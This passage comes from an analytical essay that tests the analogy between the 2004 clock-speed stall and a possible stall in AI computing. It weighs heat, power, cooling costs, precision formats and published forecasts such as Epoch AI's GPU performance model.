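About half of the assumed 9 microseconds is the minimum time an A100 takes for any matrix multiplication, however small, and the rest is network delay. Faster clocks would once have shortened the first half automatically, but engineers now have to remove the overhead itself. That overhead is large, since 9 microseconds is up to 18,000 clock cycles on an H100. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut, to 0.9 microseconds, is about the most that anything like current technology allows, because 0.9 microseconds is only several times as long as one access to main memory.

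Distance makes such a cut harder. Light in fibre travels only 180 metres in 0.9 microseconds, so chips at opposite ends of a large campus could not exchange data that quickly. Between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, a single message takes longer than the shortest possible step. Training across distant sites therefore works when each step takes about a second, but a single run cannot get close to the limit set by delay unless the sites stop waiting for each other at every step.

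## The argument from the clock-speed stall to an AI stall, premise by premise

Some writers expect AI computing to run into a wall as clock speeds did. The strongest form of their argument has four premises:

1. Clock speeds stalled when the heat from each square centimetre of silicon outgrew the cooling that buyers could afford.
2. AI accelerators now press against limits of the same kind.
3. Multicore chips were the way out last time. Accelerators already do their work in parallel, so they have no equally good way out.
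4. Growth in AI computing depends on better chips.

If all four premises hold, that growth will stall. The argument does not require chips to reach a physical limit, since clock speeds stalled well short of one.

In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) compare the old power wall to an "energy wall" in running language models. They write that the era of ever-bigger models is "ending for the same reason the GHz race ended". But they expect developers to respond much as chipmakers did, by sharing work among models of different sizes, and they don't predict a stall.

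Their comparison is loose because the energy wall concerns energy per token, which grows with the number of weights in a model, while the limit in 2004 was heat per unit of area. Splitting a model over more chips does not make each chip hotter. Lin and colleagues also say that serving a model with 405 billion weights takes "datacenter-scale power". At 8 bits, those weights fit in the memory of two Rubins, which together draw 3.6 to 4.6 kilowatts, so such a model needs a whole data centre only when it has a great many users.

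### Did heat stop clock speeds?

A rival explanation for the stall is the speed of light. A software developer commenting on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting, recalls that colleagues expected clock speeds to stop rising for this reason. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, and signals on a chip are slower and take winding paths. On this view, a chip one or two centimetres wide could never run much faster than a few gigahertz, however well it was cooled.

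Signal delay would eventually have become a problem as clock speeds rose, but heat stopped manufacturers first. Hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 gigahertz in 2004, and pipelining lets a signal take several clock cycles to cross the chip.

The first premise is therefore sound, although it depends heavily on the word "affordable". Rubin's heat flux is about the same as Prescott's, and NVIDIA's customers pay to remove the heat. Total throughput kept growing after clock speeds stalled, so anyone who applies the analogy to AI has to specify which quantity will stall.

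### Does heat already limit accelerators?

Jacob Cannell and a writer known as Veedrac debated this online in late 2021. Veedrac had argued that AI hardware still had plenty of room to improve. Cannell replied that energy already limited new GPUs (the graphics processors that most accelerators developed from) and was the constraint GPU engineers cared about most.

Cannell treated power and heat as one limit, because all the power that enters a chip leaves it as heat. NVIDIA could not sell consumers a 3-kilowatt GPU, and even its move to 350 watts had been a big step. The limits on data-centre GPUs were, if anything, tighter, and Cannell gave the 250-watt A100 as an example. If chipmakers doubled transistor density without making each transistor more efficient, the extra transistors would only add to the dark silicon. Cannell took NVIDIA's growing use of specialised circuits as a sign that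 this was already happening.

Veedrac separated the problem of supplying power from the problem of removing heat. A controller that runs on a watch battery is short of power but never gets hot. Desktop GPUs, Veedrac argued, already drew far more power than they needed to get close to their top speed. Doubling the power would much less than double their speed, and halving it would slow them only a little. Laptops used the same dies at lower power and did more work per joule. Chipmakers could therefore use extra transistors by running all of them at a more efficient speed. Veedrac added that much better cooling was available if needed, and that designers chose specialised circuits because those circuits did more work per watt and per transistor.

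NVIDIA's later chips support a position between these two. If the relation between power and speed in the 700-watt B100 and the 1,000-watt B200 held more widely, halving a chip's power would reduce its speed to about 62 percent, a larger loss than Veedrac suggested. A chip with twice the transistors and the same total power would do nearly a quarter more work, whereas Cannell's account implies no gain.

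Veedrac was right about cooling. Rubin's 1,800 watts is seven times the figure Cannell gave for the A100, and engineers have built test devices that remove several times as much heat per square centimetre as Rubin produces. Cannell was also right that energy limits the speed of some chips, as the tests of the H100 and Tenstorrent's accelerator showed.

Much of the disagreement is over what "limited" means. Power limits many accelerators in the sense that they would run faster with more of it. That leads to a stall only if nobody can supply the power and remove the heat at a price buyers accept.

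Cannell did not expect a stall soon, and gave a 65 percent chance that operations per joule would rise tenfold by 2028, with about a factor of 2 coming from manufacturing and a factor of 5 from better low-precision matrix units. Rubin has already reached the tenfold gain if lower-precision operations count, since it does 10 to 12 times as many operations per joule at 8 bits as the A100 does at 16 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin does 2.2 to 2.8 times as many as the A100.

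### The ways out in 2004 and in 2026

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running neural networks at low precision, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the remaining ways to improve AI hardware are running out. He says that GPUs' performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features chipmakers could add only once, such as matrix units, HBM and shorter number formats. He expects rack- and data-centre-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027, and AI scaling to continue for one or two more years.

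The table compares what was available to chipmakers at the time of the clock-speed stall with what is available now.

| Way out | In 2004 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More parallel units | One core per desktop processor | Accelerators already parallel; operators can add chips |
| Lower voltage | 1.2–1.4 V | About 0.75 V; much lower voltages need far more silicon |
| Shorter numbers | 32 bits or more | 4 bits |
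| Less overhead per operation | Overhead took most of the energy | Overhead takes about 11 percent |
| More silicon per package | 112 mm² (Prescott) | Up to 1,716 mm² (Rubin) |
| Better cooling | Heat sink and fan, 115 W | Cold plates; coolant in the silicon could remove about three times as much heat |

By Dally's count, shorter numbers, bigger instructions and skipped zeros made NVIDIA's chips 800 times as fast between 2012 and 2024. The same three sources might yield another factor of 9. Even that assumes that networks can work with 1-bit numbers and twice the share of zeros, and that halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed each time. Changes inside the arithmetic units therefore can't match the earlier gain.

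Dettmers still overstates the case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose by about 32 percent a year. The comparison uses 16-bit performance throughout, and the leading systems of 2019 already had 16-bit matrix units, so neither lower precision nor the introduction of matrix units explains the rise.

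Rubin's record is mixed. Its 16-bit efficiency hardly improved, as Dettmers would expect, but its 4-bit efficiency and memory bandwidth did.

Better software could also use existing chips more fully. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Dan Fu's reply to claims like these. Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software, estimates that large training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and that chips generating text often use less than 10 percent. Together AI sells computing, so it has an interest in this view.

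Training could gain at most a factor of 5, which equals five and a half years of efficiency growth at 34 percent a year. The energy savings would be smaller, because a chip draws less power while it waits for data. This software gain is available only once, like the gains from the hardware features on Dettmers's list.

Physical limits are further away than some accounts suggest. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the energy floor for conventional chips works out to 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 for a 4-bit one. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites them among its sources but puts the floor at about 100 femtojoules per operation. Rubin already uses 52 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation.

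Reaching much lower energies may take a different kind of chip. Cannell describes the end of Moore's law as a series of barriers that fewer and fewer kinds of design can pass. The end of Dennard scaling stopped fast serial processors. Cannell expects energy limits to stop GPUs next, and thinks only chips that combine memory and arithmetic, somewhat as the brain does, will get much further.

Lin and colleagues list several candidates. Intel's Hala Point links 1,152 neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons and use energy mainly when a signal arrives. Lin and colleagues say it is 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary hardware, but only on suitable work. The chip company Taalas built the weights of an 8-billion-weight language model permanently into a chip that generates 17,000 tokens per second. A Rubin that read the same weights from memory at 8 bits each could generate at most 2,400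 tokens per second for one user. But the owner of a Taalas chip can't update the weights, and the largest models have over a hundred times as many weights.

None of these designs has replaced accelerators for general AI work, so counting on them would be rash. But a list of known solutions has been incomplete before. The 2011 forecast of multicore chips' limits modelled general-purpose cores, and most of the later gains in AI came from matrix units and lower-precision numbers.

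### What buyers will pay to cool a chip

In 2005, Intel's first dual-core desktop processor cost $999 and drew up to 130 watts, or about $8 per watt. Colossus, which xAI built in Tennessee, was the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. Its hardware cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, or about $23 per watt. The hardware cost comes to $35,000 for each of the 200,000 accelerators, including a share of the other equipment.

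Suppose better cooling and more power make a chip 10 percent faster. If buyers value speed in proportion to what they already pay, the improvement is worth $100 to the desktop owner and $3,500 to the owner of Colossus. If power rises with speed as it does between the B100 and B200, a 10 percent gain in speed takes about 15 percent more power, which adds only roughly $450 to an H100's electricity bill over five years.

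A pump, a noisy fan or an outdoor radiator would also put off most desktop buyers, and their processors would sit idle for much of the day. An AI company runs its chips around the clock in a building designed to cool them. Heat that made a faster desktop processor impractical can therefore be an ordinary expense for an accelerator. This difference weakens the inference from the clock-speed stall to an AI stall more than any single cooling technology does.

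### How much growth depends on better chips

More power and more chips can make up for slower progress in chip efficiency, but only while operators can get them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes almost all of the 1.34-fold yearly gain in leading systems' efficiency to better chips. These systems' performance grew 2.5-fold a year, and the remaining factor of 1.87 came from using more power.

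Efficiency gains of 34 percent a year compound to a factor of 4.3 over five years. If those gains stopped while power kept growing as before, AI computing would be a factor of 4.3 below its old trend after five years. That gap equals 1.6 years of growth at the old rate of 2.5-fold a year. But without the efficiency gains, computing would grow only 1.87-fold a year, so it would reach the old trend's five-year level about 2.3 years late.

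Losing efficiency gains is more serious if power grows slowly. The table shows how much computing grows in five years with and without those gains. The last column shows how many years computing would take to grow by the lost factor of 4.3 if the gains had continued.

| Growth in power | With efficiency gains | Without them | Growth lost (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87-fold a year | 98-fold | 23-fold | 1.6 |
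| 15 percent a year | 8.7-fold | 2-fold | 3.4 |
| None | 4.3-fold | None | 5 |

When power is fixed, efficiency is the only source of growth. Losing it then turns slow growth into a complete stall.

The middle row matches a forecast for the world's data centres. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of running AI, cites a forecast that their electricity use will rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, or about 15 percent a year. The paper already calls the "Power Wall" a binding constraint, but uses the term for the supply of electricity, not the heat of a chip. AI's electricity use can grow faster than the data-centre total for some years by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

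*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also projects that, if growth continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million accelerators, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. It would be 100 times as fast as Colossus. With chips no better or cheaper than those in Colossus, the same performance would take 20 million accelerators, $700 billion and 30 gigawatts.

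The fourth premise is too strong as stated, because AI computing could grow for years without better chips, though each year of growth would cost much more than it does now. If chips stopped improving, limits on money and electricity would probably slow growth before heat did.

### A forecast built on physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) shows how a forecast of a stall can work in detail. It drew on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that two features explained almost all the differences in their speed. The fitted equation is

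$$\log_{10} F = 10.07 + 0.92 \log_{10} N - 0.40 \log_{10} s$$

where *F* is the number of 32-bit operations per second, *N* the number of cores and *s* the process size in nanometres (the number in a manufacturing process's name). Doubling the cores makes a chip 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast.

Epoch AI then extended both trends until each met a limit. Process size stops shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, the low end of which is close to the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can fit more cores only by using fewer transistors for each. GPUs used for AI had at least about 2.4 million transistors per core, while the lowest figure for any GPU was 600,000. Dropping to 600,000 would allow four times as many cores and about 3.6 times the speed.

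The median forecast had transistors reaching their limit in 2030 and cores in 2033. Speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The forecast left out matrix units and stacked chips, and counted only 32-bit operations. It did not model heat directly, although some of the size limits it used accounted for heat. It predicted little gain from larger dies because, by Pollack's rule, ten times the area would give only about three times the performance. But Pollack's rule describes a single core that grows more complex. A second die can double the speed of parallel arithmetic, as it did in the B200.

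Process size is also a weak basis for a physical limit. Epoch AI acknowledges that the term seems "made-up", although process size tracked real dimensions well in the data. But the numbers in process names have since fallen much faster than the spacing of the wires, so the size in a name can approach the width of an atom while most of the chip's features remain far larger.

The main forecast is still unresolved because its predicted end date has not arrived. Evidence on the predicted growth rate is mixed. Epoch AI expected the speed of top GPUs to double every 2.7 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a similar rate for AI chips at 32-bit precision, 28 percent a year or a doubling every 2.8 years, but it uses Epoch AI's own hardware data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found faster growth for NVIDIA's data-centre chips, with speed doubling every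 1.69 years at 32-bit precision and every 1.44 years at 16-bit.

The predicted ceiling has mattered little for AI. Two years before the earliest date predicted for the plateau, each accelerator in Colossus already did about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, the top of the predicted range. Rubin does four times as many at 16 bits and 35 times as many at 4 bits. The forecast was about 32-bit operations outside the matrix units, so these figures don't contradict it, but anyone who read it in 2022 as a limit on AI hardware would have been wrong within three years.

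### What physical limits can and cannot predict

*Model Combination and Adjustment* uses the clock-speed stall to show when knowing the cause of a trend is more useful than extrapolating it. Clock speeds had risen for decades through several changes of technology, so extrapolation suggested they would keep rising. Someone who compared the growth in speed with the slower fall in energy per operation could have expected trouble around 2005.

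One commenter objected that this sounded like hindsight. The research that Sebastian Nickel posted in reply supports both sides. The industry's 2001 roadmap correctly expected a "Red Brick Wall" between 2003 and 2005, when manufacturers would face problems with no known solution they could use. But Nickel found many warnings that progress might stop and no predictions that it would. The roadmap's editions did not list heat among the reasons for slower clock growth until 2007, three years after the stall.

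Forecasters can therefore use physics to identify which part of a technology is likely to fail, and sometimes when, but physics is much less reliable for predicting how people will respond. Wulf and McKee assumed a fixed cache miss rate, the 2011 multicore forecast assumed a fixed power budget, and Epoch AI assumed a fixed number format. Engineers or buyers then changed each of these.

The method works best for narrow quantities with few substitutes, such as supply voltage or the energy of a 16-bit operation. Total AI computing also depends on budgets, electricity and developers' choice of arithmetic, which transistor properties do not determine.

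The 2004 clock-speed stall is also only one precedent, and choosing it alone largely determines the forecast. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends combining several comparisons and then adjusting for known causes. Other precedents include transistor counts, which kept doubling despite repeated predictions that they would stop, and the memory wall, which appeared years later than predicted and in a different kind of program.
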